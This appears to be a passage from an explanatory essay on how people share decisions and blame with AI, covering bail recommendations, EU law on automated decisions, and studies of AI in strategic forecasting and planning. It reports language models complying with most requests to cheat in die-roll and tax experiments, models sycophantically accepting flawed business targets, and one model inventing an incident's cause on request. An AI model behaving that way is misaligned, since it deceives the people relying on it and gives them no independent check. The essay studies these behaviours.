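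Until someone runs that test, a company that gives its AI agents job titles has reason to follow the suggestion of Wiles and colleagues and name a person who answers for each agent's work, because an agent can't lose a bonus for poor work.

### Asking an AI to cheat

People can also avoid responsibility before a decision by being vague about what they want from an AI. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 people report ten die rolls for money. For each roll, participants earned the number they reported in cents, and nothing stopped them from lying. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest.

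Other participants had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

- About 75% were honest if they had to specify which number to report for each roll.
- About 50% were honest if they chose example data to train the machine.
- Only about 15% were honest if they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same figures. The dial measure somewhat overstates people's dishonesty, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating. But the main findings also held when the researchers measured how far the reports exceeded the real rolls.

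The likely reason is that a vague goal let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. But the experiments did not establish that people felt less responsible. Köbis and colleagues also asked about moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers.

These results are compatible with the bank experiments. The bank participants judged a mistake that they had not chosen and did not profit from, whereas the die rollers decided in advance and kept the money. Köbis and colleagues also compared delegating a task with doing it oneself, rather than comparing an AI partner with a human one. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a person and a machine, they did not clearly ask the machine to cheat more on the die rolls. In a similar experiment about taxes, the difference was small. Part of the problem may therefore be delegation itself, whether to a person or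 a machine.

Replacing a human subordinate with an AI still removes a safeguard, because the human may refuse. People complied with only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The language models complied with about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. All four are now old, and newer models may refuse more often.

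A vague goal risks giving a manager a reason not to look closely at what an AI recommends. If she tells a pricing model to maximise revenue and it recommends overcharging customers who can't easily switch, rejecting the recommendation means openly giving up the money. If she approves the prices without asking how the model set them, she can tell herself that she never chose to overcharge anyone.

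### Cover for bail judges

Expected blame can change decisions even when a model provides no new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Judges already received a prediction of how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, they also began to receive a recommendation not to require money bail, but only for defendants whose predicted risk was low or moderate.

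The recommendation raised lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, an increase of about 50%. The predictions stayed the same, so the recommendation should have had no effect if judges used the tool only for information. Albright estimated the increase by comparing the change in decisions for these defendants with the change for high-risk ones. A second method, which compared defendants just below and just above the high-risk cut-off before and after June 2011, also gave an increase of about 50% for these marginal cases.

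Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced for being lenient. A judge has a reason to be too harsh, because mistaken releases are the only errors that come to light. When the recommendation is lenient, she can share the blame for a bad release with the legislature that introduced the recommendation, and she may attract more blame if she ignores it and is wrong. In the formula, F falls and O rises.

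This fits the results well, but Albright inferred it from the judges' decisions and did not measure what they feared. Judges may instead have read the recommendation as what the legislature wanted, and followed it out of respect for the law. Differences between judges give the cover explanation some further support. Those who handled more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, so Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same score. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places expected the recommendation to give them less political protection, though other differences between those places could also explain the pattern.

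The protection from blame that a recommendation offers can improve decisions or make them worse. Angelova and colleagues found that many bail judges detain the wrong people, so a push towards leniency may help. But a judge who knows something alarming about a defendant rated low-risk would also be safer following the recommendation to release him, because she could point to it if the release went badly.

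It is also unclear whether the public blames judges less when they use AI. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, ran two survey experiments about judges on three representative American samples. According to the review *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, this and related work found that people tend to blame a judge more for a sentencing mistake made after using AI advice than for one made without AI.

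The Kentucky judges may still have been right to feel protected. A judge who receives a recommendation in every case can't choose to be one who never used AI. She can only follow the recommendation or depart from it, so she cares about which choice would bring more blame if it proved wrong. She may also care more about what the legislature, the local press or other judges think than about what the average American says in a survey.

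### Seeming too dependent on AI

Other workers face the opposite pressure, because following an AI can make them look as if they lack judgement of their own. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers to sort images with help from an AI. The freelancers gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's recommendation and could switch to it. A human resources specialist would help decide which freelancers to invite back at double the pay.

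For a randomly chosen group of workers, the specialist would see only their accuracy. This group switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. The other workers knew that the specialist would also see how often they switched, and they switched in 26.2% of cases. As a result, they were less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%). They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

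The workers had little reason to worry, since they knew that the specialist was supposed to judge them only on how accurate they would be if they repeated the task with the same help. Telling some of them that the specialist also knew about their good track records did not solve the problem. They most feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement. The share who wanted their public feedback to praise that confidence more than doubled when the feedback was going to show how much they had used AI.

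Their fears may have been justified. Almog rehired some of the workers to rate others, and these raters penalised people for using the AI, even though the raters' own pay depended only on choosing someone accurate. Accepting three more recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong.

This kind of penalty applies even when the recommendation is right. Suppose a worker loses 1 point for a mistake, whether or not she followed the AI, and loses another 0.2 whenever she is seen to follow it. She will then override the AI whenever she thinks its recommendation has more than a 40% chance of being wrong, so she will reject some recommendations that she believes are probably right.

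The judges and the freelancers faced different expectations from others. The legislature backed the Kentucky recommendation, while the freelancers were trying to prove they were good at the job. A company can create either kind of pressure without meaning to. If it displays everyone's override rate on a dashboard, staff will try to guess what rate their boss wants and may override too much or too little as a result.

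### How followers see leaders who use AI

A leader may worry about her own staff in the same way. In *Understanding the Nuances of How Followers Perceive AI Leadership*, Gordon (2026) asked American undergraduates to imagine working for a human leader, an AI leader or a human leader who used AI. In the first experiment, with 281 students, trust averaged 5.0 out of 7 for the human leader, 4.7 for the human who used AI and 4.3 for the AI.

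Part of this gap came from the descriptions. The students rated the AI leader as less friendly and considerate partly because the descriptions portrayed it that way. In a second experiment, with 420 students, Gordon removed the descriptions and told students only which kind of leader they had. The differences in trust were smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

Whether the leader explained decisions mattered much more. In the second experiment, trust averaged 4.9 for leaders who explained their decisions and 3.3 for those who didn't. Explanations helped human leaders about equally whether or not they used AI, and helped the AI leader less. A leader worried about how her use of AI will look may therefore do better to explain her decisions than to override good advice to seem independent.

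The one warning for leaders who share decisions with AI came from the second group of students. When they imagined a data breach, they expected the leader who used AI to handle it less well than either the human or the AI alone. Gordon suggests that they may have been unsure who was really making the decisions. Most of the students were in their first year, and they were rating a leader they had only read about. They also rated trust and competence rather than blame, so the study doesn't show whom they would have held responsible if the leader had made a mistake.

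*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) comes slightly closer to answering that question, with an experiment on human advisers whom an AI assistant could correct. Its results suggest that people still held the human adviser responsible. But the experiment did not measure responsibility directly, so this too is an inference from how much people trusted the adviser, the AI and the two as a team.

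### What European law requires

The law settles some of these questions by assigning duties, regardless of who feels responsible. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a loan refusal can. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

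A bank can't get around this by having an employee approve every output without looking. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores produced by the German agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to grant a loan, even though the lender formally makes the final decision.

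Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. High-risk systems include many used for hiring and credit scoring. Article 26 requires the organisation using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

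These rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, a European bank in December 2026 must already comply with Article 22 but has about another year to prepare for Article 14.

Both laws place these duties on organisations, not on the employee who reviews a case, so they affect her decision to override mainly through her employer. A bank that must show its reviews are real has a reason to give her enough time and not to punish her for reasonable overrides, which lowers O. But neither article requires her to be good at spotting mistakes, which was Green's main objection to such rules. Rewarding her for vigilance also gets expensive when mistakes are rare.

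The rules could also leave her blamed for decisions she has little control over. In the bank experiments, people held the human more responsible when she seemed freer to choose than her partner did. A formal right to override the model makes her look free to choose, even if she has no real chance to check its figures.

A bank can at least avoid paperwork rules that push an employee towards accepting a model's recommendation. If she has to give written reasons only when she overrides the model, a mistaken override leaves a signed explanation for others to criticise, while a mistaken acceptance leaves only the model's score. Asking her to explain a random sample of acceptances as well would reduce this difference. It would also give the bank some evidence to show a regulator that she had actually reviewed the cases.

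## Whether the findings hold for strategic decisions

Loan officers, judges and inspectors make the same kind of decision hundreds of times a year, but a company may enter a new country only once in a decade. Its results there three years later will also depend on exchange rates, rivals and luck. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) describes strategic decisions as complex, ambiguous and high-stakes, with delayed and noisy feedback. These features make it hard to find out whether an executive should have followed an AI's advice.

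Suppose an executive is right in 60% of the cases where she disagrees with a model, so her overrides do more good than harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, her company would need to know the outcomes of about 190 disagreements. A loan officer who overrides a model once every working day would reach that number in less than a year, but an executive who does so five times a year would need almost 40 years.

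Researchers need substitutes for real outcomes. Past decisions are a poor test of a language model because its training data may include the results. Some researchers ask experts to rate proposed strategies, some use business simulations, and others ask for forecasts of outcomes that will be known within weeks.

Expert ratings are less reliable than they sound. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 practising managers scored AI-written answers to ten business problems. The average correlation between two managers' scores was only 0.16. This is partly because the managers gave nearly every answer high marks, which also means their ratings could hardly be used to tell good advice from bad.

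### Managers who consult an AI

*Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment from December 2024 with 976 managers, who averaged about four years of managerial experience. Each watched a three-minute video on strategy, then wrote at least 250 words on how a profitable start-up could halve restaurant food waste within five years. They estimated the plan's chance of success and then revised it.

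About a third of the managers, chosen at random, revised their plans alone. Others could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. The rest had a purpose-built system of three GPT-4o agents: one sorted requests, one proposed strategies and one gave coaching. Both AI systems had the same name and looked the same on screen. Two experts then rated every plan from 1 to 5 without knowing which group it came from. The table shows how much more scores rose in each AI group than among managers who worked alone.

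| | Quality, GPT-4o | Quality, three agents | Own estimate of success, GPT-4o | Own estimate of success, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 976 managers | +0.26 (p = 0.006) | −0.03 (p = 0.70) | +1.7 points (p = 0.06) | +3.3 points (p < 0.001) |
| 184 with at least 10 years as managers | +0.20 (p = 0.35) | +0.42 (p = 0.046) | +0.8 points (p = 0.66) | +4.0 points (p = 0.07) |
| 113 with a PhD | +0.55 (p = 0.10) | +0.16 (p = 0.50) | +4.7 points (p = 0.04) | +8.4 points (p < 0.001) |

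GPT-4o modestly improved managers' plans. The purpose-built system used the same underlying model and made managers more optimistic, but it didn't improve their plans on average. Camuffo and colleagues had deliberately made the test hard for the purpose-built system by using a fairly simple problem and only three of the ten agents in their full design.

The gain for experienced managers is encouraging but uncertain. It is barely statistically significant, and when a study examines several groups and outcomes, one such result could easily be due to chance. The estimates for this group are also too imprecise to show that the purpose-built system was better than ordinary GPT-4o. Camuffo and colleagues write that experienced managers improved without becoming overconfident. But these managers' confidence in their plans rose by 0.39 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.23 for everyone who used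 the system. Some increase would be reasonable if their plans had improved.

Managers with PhDs became much more optimistic with the purpose-built system but did not write detectably better plans. With ordinary GPT-4o, their plans may have improved more than those of managers in general, so the problem seems to be how they used the purpose-built system. Even before consulting an AI, participants gave their start-ups a 63% chance of success on average, which seems very high for a firm that has to halve restaurant food waste.

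This study is unusual in having some evidence about whether participants or the AI did the thinking. Camuffo and colleagues used language models to classify 1,273 messages that participants sent to the AI. Participants asked it to do the whole task in about 32% of first messages but only 19% of third messages, when more of them asked it to evaluate or refine an idea. Among PhD holders, 64% of those with the purpose-built system asked only one question, compared with 34% of those with GPT-4o. Experienced managers were more likely to use the purpose-built system to test and improve their own ideas.

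These messages show what managers asked for, not how much influence the AI had. A manager may ask for a complete strategy and reject it, or ask one small question and change her whole plan because of the answer. Since everyone wrote a plan before consulting the AI, comparing the first plan, the AI's suggestions and the final plan would come closer to measuring real authority.

Another experiment, by Tim Kanis, Justus Emanuel Mann and Jutta Stumpf-Wollersheim, measured how managers felt about their decisions. According to a summary from the Academy of Management, managers who used AI under time pressure considered more factors, but felt more overloaded and had a weaker sense of ownership. Their foresight did not improve. The weaker sense of ownership may mean that the AI had more influence, but people can also feel detached from a decision they made themselves.

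### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that an AI can change executives' judgements. About 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

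In *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, Çelebi (2025) reports that forecasts rose by $5.11 on average after people consulted ChatGPT and fell by $2.20 after others talked to peers. The ChatGPT group's forecasts became less accurate, while the peer group's became more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence.

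Because the researchers assigned people at random and recorded both forecasts, the experiment is good evidence that consulting ChatGPT led to more optimistic forecasts than talking to peers. It is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT makes forecasts less accurate, because everyone was forecasting the same price on the same day. If both groups started at $150 and moved by the average amounts, which group was more accurate would depend entirely on where the price ended up.

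| Price a month later | Error before consulting anyone | Error after ChatGPT | Error after talking to peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $145 | $5.00 | $10.11 | $2.80 |
| $160 | $10.00 | $4.89 | $12.20 |

The 300 people therefore provide only one real test of whether more optimism was a good idea. A better test would ask 300 people about 50 unrelated companies over different months, since raising the number of people to 3,000 would not help. The experiment also used a version of ChatGPT without live market data. Much stronger models can now access current news, and they might give quite different advice if they no longer had to rely on an old upward trend.

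The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's detailed, confident answers impressed people, and that peers made one another more cautious because nobody wanted to look naive. Both explanations are plausible, but the study's design can't separate them. People may also have become more optimistic simply because they spent longer with the chart, in which case ChatGPT may have had no effect of its own. A third group that reconsidered its forecasts alone would have shown whether this happened.

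The researchers recommend consulting an AI and then taking its answer to a meeting. This might combine the AI's information with the group's caution, but nobody in the experiment did both. If everyone at the meeting has consulted the same model, they may also mistake its repeated answer for independent agreement.

### Judging new ventures

Whether an executive should give an AI more influence depends partly on how well it judges strategies on its own. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim ran two relevant studies in 2024, when GPT-4 was one of the strongest models. They worked with a start-up accelerator to compare business plans written by a language model with plans by entrepreneurs seeking investment. They also used data from a start-up competition to compare a model's evaluations of business plans with those of investors. In both cases, they found the AI's work comparable to that of the people.

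The model's evaluations had a correlation of about 0.52 with the investors'. This is moderate agreement, but it doesn't show that either set of evaluations was accurate, because a model that had learned investors' biases could produce the same correlation.

A language model may judge the same plan differently each time. Doshi, Bell and colleagues examined this in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (2025), using models that are now far behind the best. According to Camuffo and colleagues, the results showed that single AI evaluations could be erratic and biased, but combining many of them produced reliable judgements.

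Averaging helps because random errors tend to cancel out. If several evaluations share the same bias but their random errors are unrelated, then

average squared error = bias² + variance of the random part ÷ number of evaluations.

Suppose a model tends to overrate a certain kind of venture by 5 points, and its scores also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10. One evaluation has an average squared error of 125. Averaging ten evaluations reduces this to 35, but averaging more cannot reduce it below 25, the square of the 5-point bias. Pooling different models removes more of the error only if they have different biases.

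*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a later study, tested forecasts against real results for 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. People and models read the same anonymous 500-word summaries, then predicted which projects would raise the most money. The projects began after the models' training data ended, and the researchers collected all the forecasts over three days around the start of November 2025, while fundraising was still open.

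The models compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and their choices produced a ranking. The researchers similarly built a ranking from the choices of 346 managers, and asked three investors with MBA training to rank all 30 projects on camera without any technology.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
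| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than chance. Gemini clearly beat the managers (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Rankings that combined people's and AI's were no better than the best model's. In other experiments, too, people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone.

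But the researchers identified the best of 19 models only after the results were in, whereas a company would have had to choose one beforehand. General reputation would not have been a safe guide, since the Claude models ranked near the bottom despite scoring well on most common benchmarks. A fairer test would compare the combined forecasts with those of a model the researchers picked in advance.

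The tournament is the best evidence here that a language model can outperform managers on an uncertain business question, but it measured only forecasts. No manager saw Gemini's ranking before making her own, and nobody invested money in the projects. Everyone also worked from the same summaries, so people had no private information. An investor who could meet the founders might have done better, although the underwriters and bail judges show that extra information doesn't always help.

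### Running a simulated company

Simulations can test a series of decisions, including how a player responds when conditions change. In a game based on the American car industry, 344 people and GPT-4o each ran a virtual company. The experiment ran from February to July 2024, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). Players made decisions for each financial year and could be fired by a virtual board. heise online's *AI as boss* reports that the researchers compared GPT-4o with the two best students and the two best managers, who came from a South Asian bank.

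GPT-4o outperformed people on nearly every measure. It designed appealing cars, controlled costs and responded well to market signals. But after an unexpected fall in demand, like the one in the Covid-19 pandemic, the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the students. GPT-4o had pursued short-term growth and profit, while the best students had kept more room to adapt.

The researchers concluded that AI lacks the human intuition and foresight needed for such shocks. Their results only partly support this, because the best managers made the same mistake as GPT-4o, and the board also dismissed them sooner than the students. The students may simply have been more cautious. A comparison with four people, chosen because they had done best, is also weak evidence of how GPT-4o would compare with a typical executive. One of the researchers had founded the company that designed the game, so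 independent tests would be especially useful.

Much stronger models than GPT-4o are now available, but Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, found that progress in strategy was uneven. They had 34 models play Back Bay Battery, a business-school game in which players divide investment between an established battery business and a newer technology. Players have to wait for results and can't reverse their decisions.

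The models improved greatly until early 2025. But leading models from later that year, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, did worse than earlier models and MBA students, partly because they invested too much in the established business. A company should therefore test a new model on its own kind of problem before replacing an old one with it, even if the new model is better at almost everything else.

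Neither simulation shows who decides when an executive works with an AI, because people and AI played separately. But the car game suggests one danger of working together. If the executive and the AI both tend to favor short-term growth, she may see no reason to object to its recommendation, and having a person in charge will then provide little protection.

### Fashionable advice

A recommendation can also be persuasive because it matches what business schools and management magazines already favour. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked language models to choose between two strategies in each of seven common business dilemmas. The models mostly preferred distinctive products over cheap standard ones, helping workers over automating their jobs, and the long term over the short term. The researchers call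 such advice "trendslop".

*Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in about 15,000 simulations. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often made little difference. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* explains that the researchers also varied the company, for example comparing a start-up with a conglomerate. The models still tended to give the same answers.

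Giving different companies the same advice is a problem if they need different strategies. Suppose half of them would do better with distinctive products and half with low prices. A model that always recommends distinctive products would be right half the time, no better than chance, but it could write a convincing explanation for each company. Some ideas are popular because they usually work, though, and the study did not establish which strategy would have worked, so it can't show how often the advice was wrong.

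The models' stated preferences may also differ from how they would spend money. They recommended long-term options when asked to choose, but in Allen and McDonald's game, leading models invested too much in the established business at the expense of the new one. Executives can therefore learn more about how a model would manage a budget by having it allocate money than by asking which option it prefers.

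Romasanta and colleagues measured only the models' choices, so their study can't show whether executives follow this advice. The risk is greatest when an executive asks a model to find the options. If her rivals consult similar models, they may all end up with much the same strategy, which is especially unhelpful if she wants to set her company apart. The researchers still see a use for AI in finding alternatives and blind spots. An executive could ask it for the strongest case for the unfashionable option instead of asking which option is better.

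### Vague and mistaken instructions

Strategic advice also depends on how well the executive describes the problem. Ozturk Birim and colleagues wrote 30 business scenarios, ten of them strategic, and put three kinds of ambiguity into each. In one, a company had to decide whether to launch an AI companion that test users were becoming emotionally attached to. Its constitution banned features that create dependency, while an investor wanted users to return as often as possible. The task also called for "broad market adoption" without defining it.

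Four models had to identify which kinds of ambiguity each task contained. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 92%, GPT-5.1 88% and DeepSeek 3.2 Chat 83%. These scores look better than they are because the models had to pick exactly three of four possible kinds, so random guessing would have been right 75% of the time.

Gemini recommended a decision before and after management experts answered clarifying questions it had written. Claude scored the recommendations from 1 to 5. With everything clarified, the average score for respecting the task's constraints rose from 3.2 to 4.5. Claude also agreed more with the recommendations and rated their reasoning higher, but it rated them equally easy to put into practice with or without clarification. An executive therefore can't infer from a detailed, practical plan that it matches what she wanted.

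Better reasoning did not always change the decision. For the AI companion, Gemini recommended a slower launch with safeguards both before and after the clarifications. Part of the improvement in scores is unsurprising, because a model can more easily follow a clearly stated constraint.

The researchers also gave the models mistaken or improper instructions, to test for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user seems to want. They used only one scenario of each kind:

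- One defined broad adoption of a product for a worldwide problem as 100 users in the first month. Claude objected, but the other three models accepted the target.
- Another required a company to move half of its existing bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales unchanged. Claude and Gemini objected, GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but tried to work around it, and DeepSeek went along with it.
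- In the third, a manager wanted someone to invent the cause of an incident to meet a customer's deadline. Only DeepSeek complied.

One scenario of each kind is far too few to rank the models, and much stronger models have come out since. The bottle target is also less clearly impossible than the researchers suggest, because the company could find new bottle customers to replace those who switched. The examples do show that a model may object to an obviously dishonest request and still accept a foolish business target.

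Unlike trendslop, sycophancy leaves the executive with real authority. But it gives her no independent check on her judgement. If she says she favours an acquisition and the model then recommends it, she may think she has a second opinion when she has only her own. About a third of executives say they trust AI more than themselves, so its agreement could make them much too confident.

An executive can reduce this risk by asking for an assessment before she reveals her preference, although a model with no preference to follow may give fashionable advice instead. Ozturk Birim and colleagues did not test what managers did with the advice, so their study can't show whether managers would have caught the errors the models let through.

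### What carries over from other decisions

The newest models named in these studies date from late 2025. A stronger model may well write better plans and more accurate forecasts, but it would not make strategic decisions more frequent or bring their results sooner. It would also give an executive less reason to check its work, as a good subordinate does for a boss in Aghion and Tirole's account.

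The food-waste task, the venture tournament and the car game also leave out the strongest reason for overriding a model, which is having private information. The car-parts buyers had such information from suppliers, and a chief executive may know that a rival is privately looking for a buyer, or that two of her senior managers can't work together. The three studies therefore can't show how well executives use what they know privately, or whether its benefits outweigh the harm they do when they override good advice.

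Csaszar (2026) argues in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable, and that a chief executive asking a language model for the company's next move is the wrong approach. Breaking a decision into forecasts with dates is one way to make it easier to verify. Before entering Brazil, for example, a company could forecast how much it will cost to win each customer in the first six months, when a regulator will approve the product, and whether the main rival will cut its prices.

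If the executive recorded her forecasts before and after seeing the model's, the company would eventually learn whether the model had moved her forecasts in the right direction. Five decisions a year with ten disagreements each would produce 190 disagreements in about four years instead of almost 40. Learning from them would take longer in practice, because forecasts about the same market tend to be right or wrong together. The company would also need to keep forecasts for the options it rejected and check those it can. If it decides not to enter Brazil, it may never learn what acquiring customers there would have cost, but it can still find out whether the regulator approved a rival's product.
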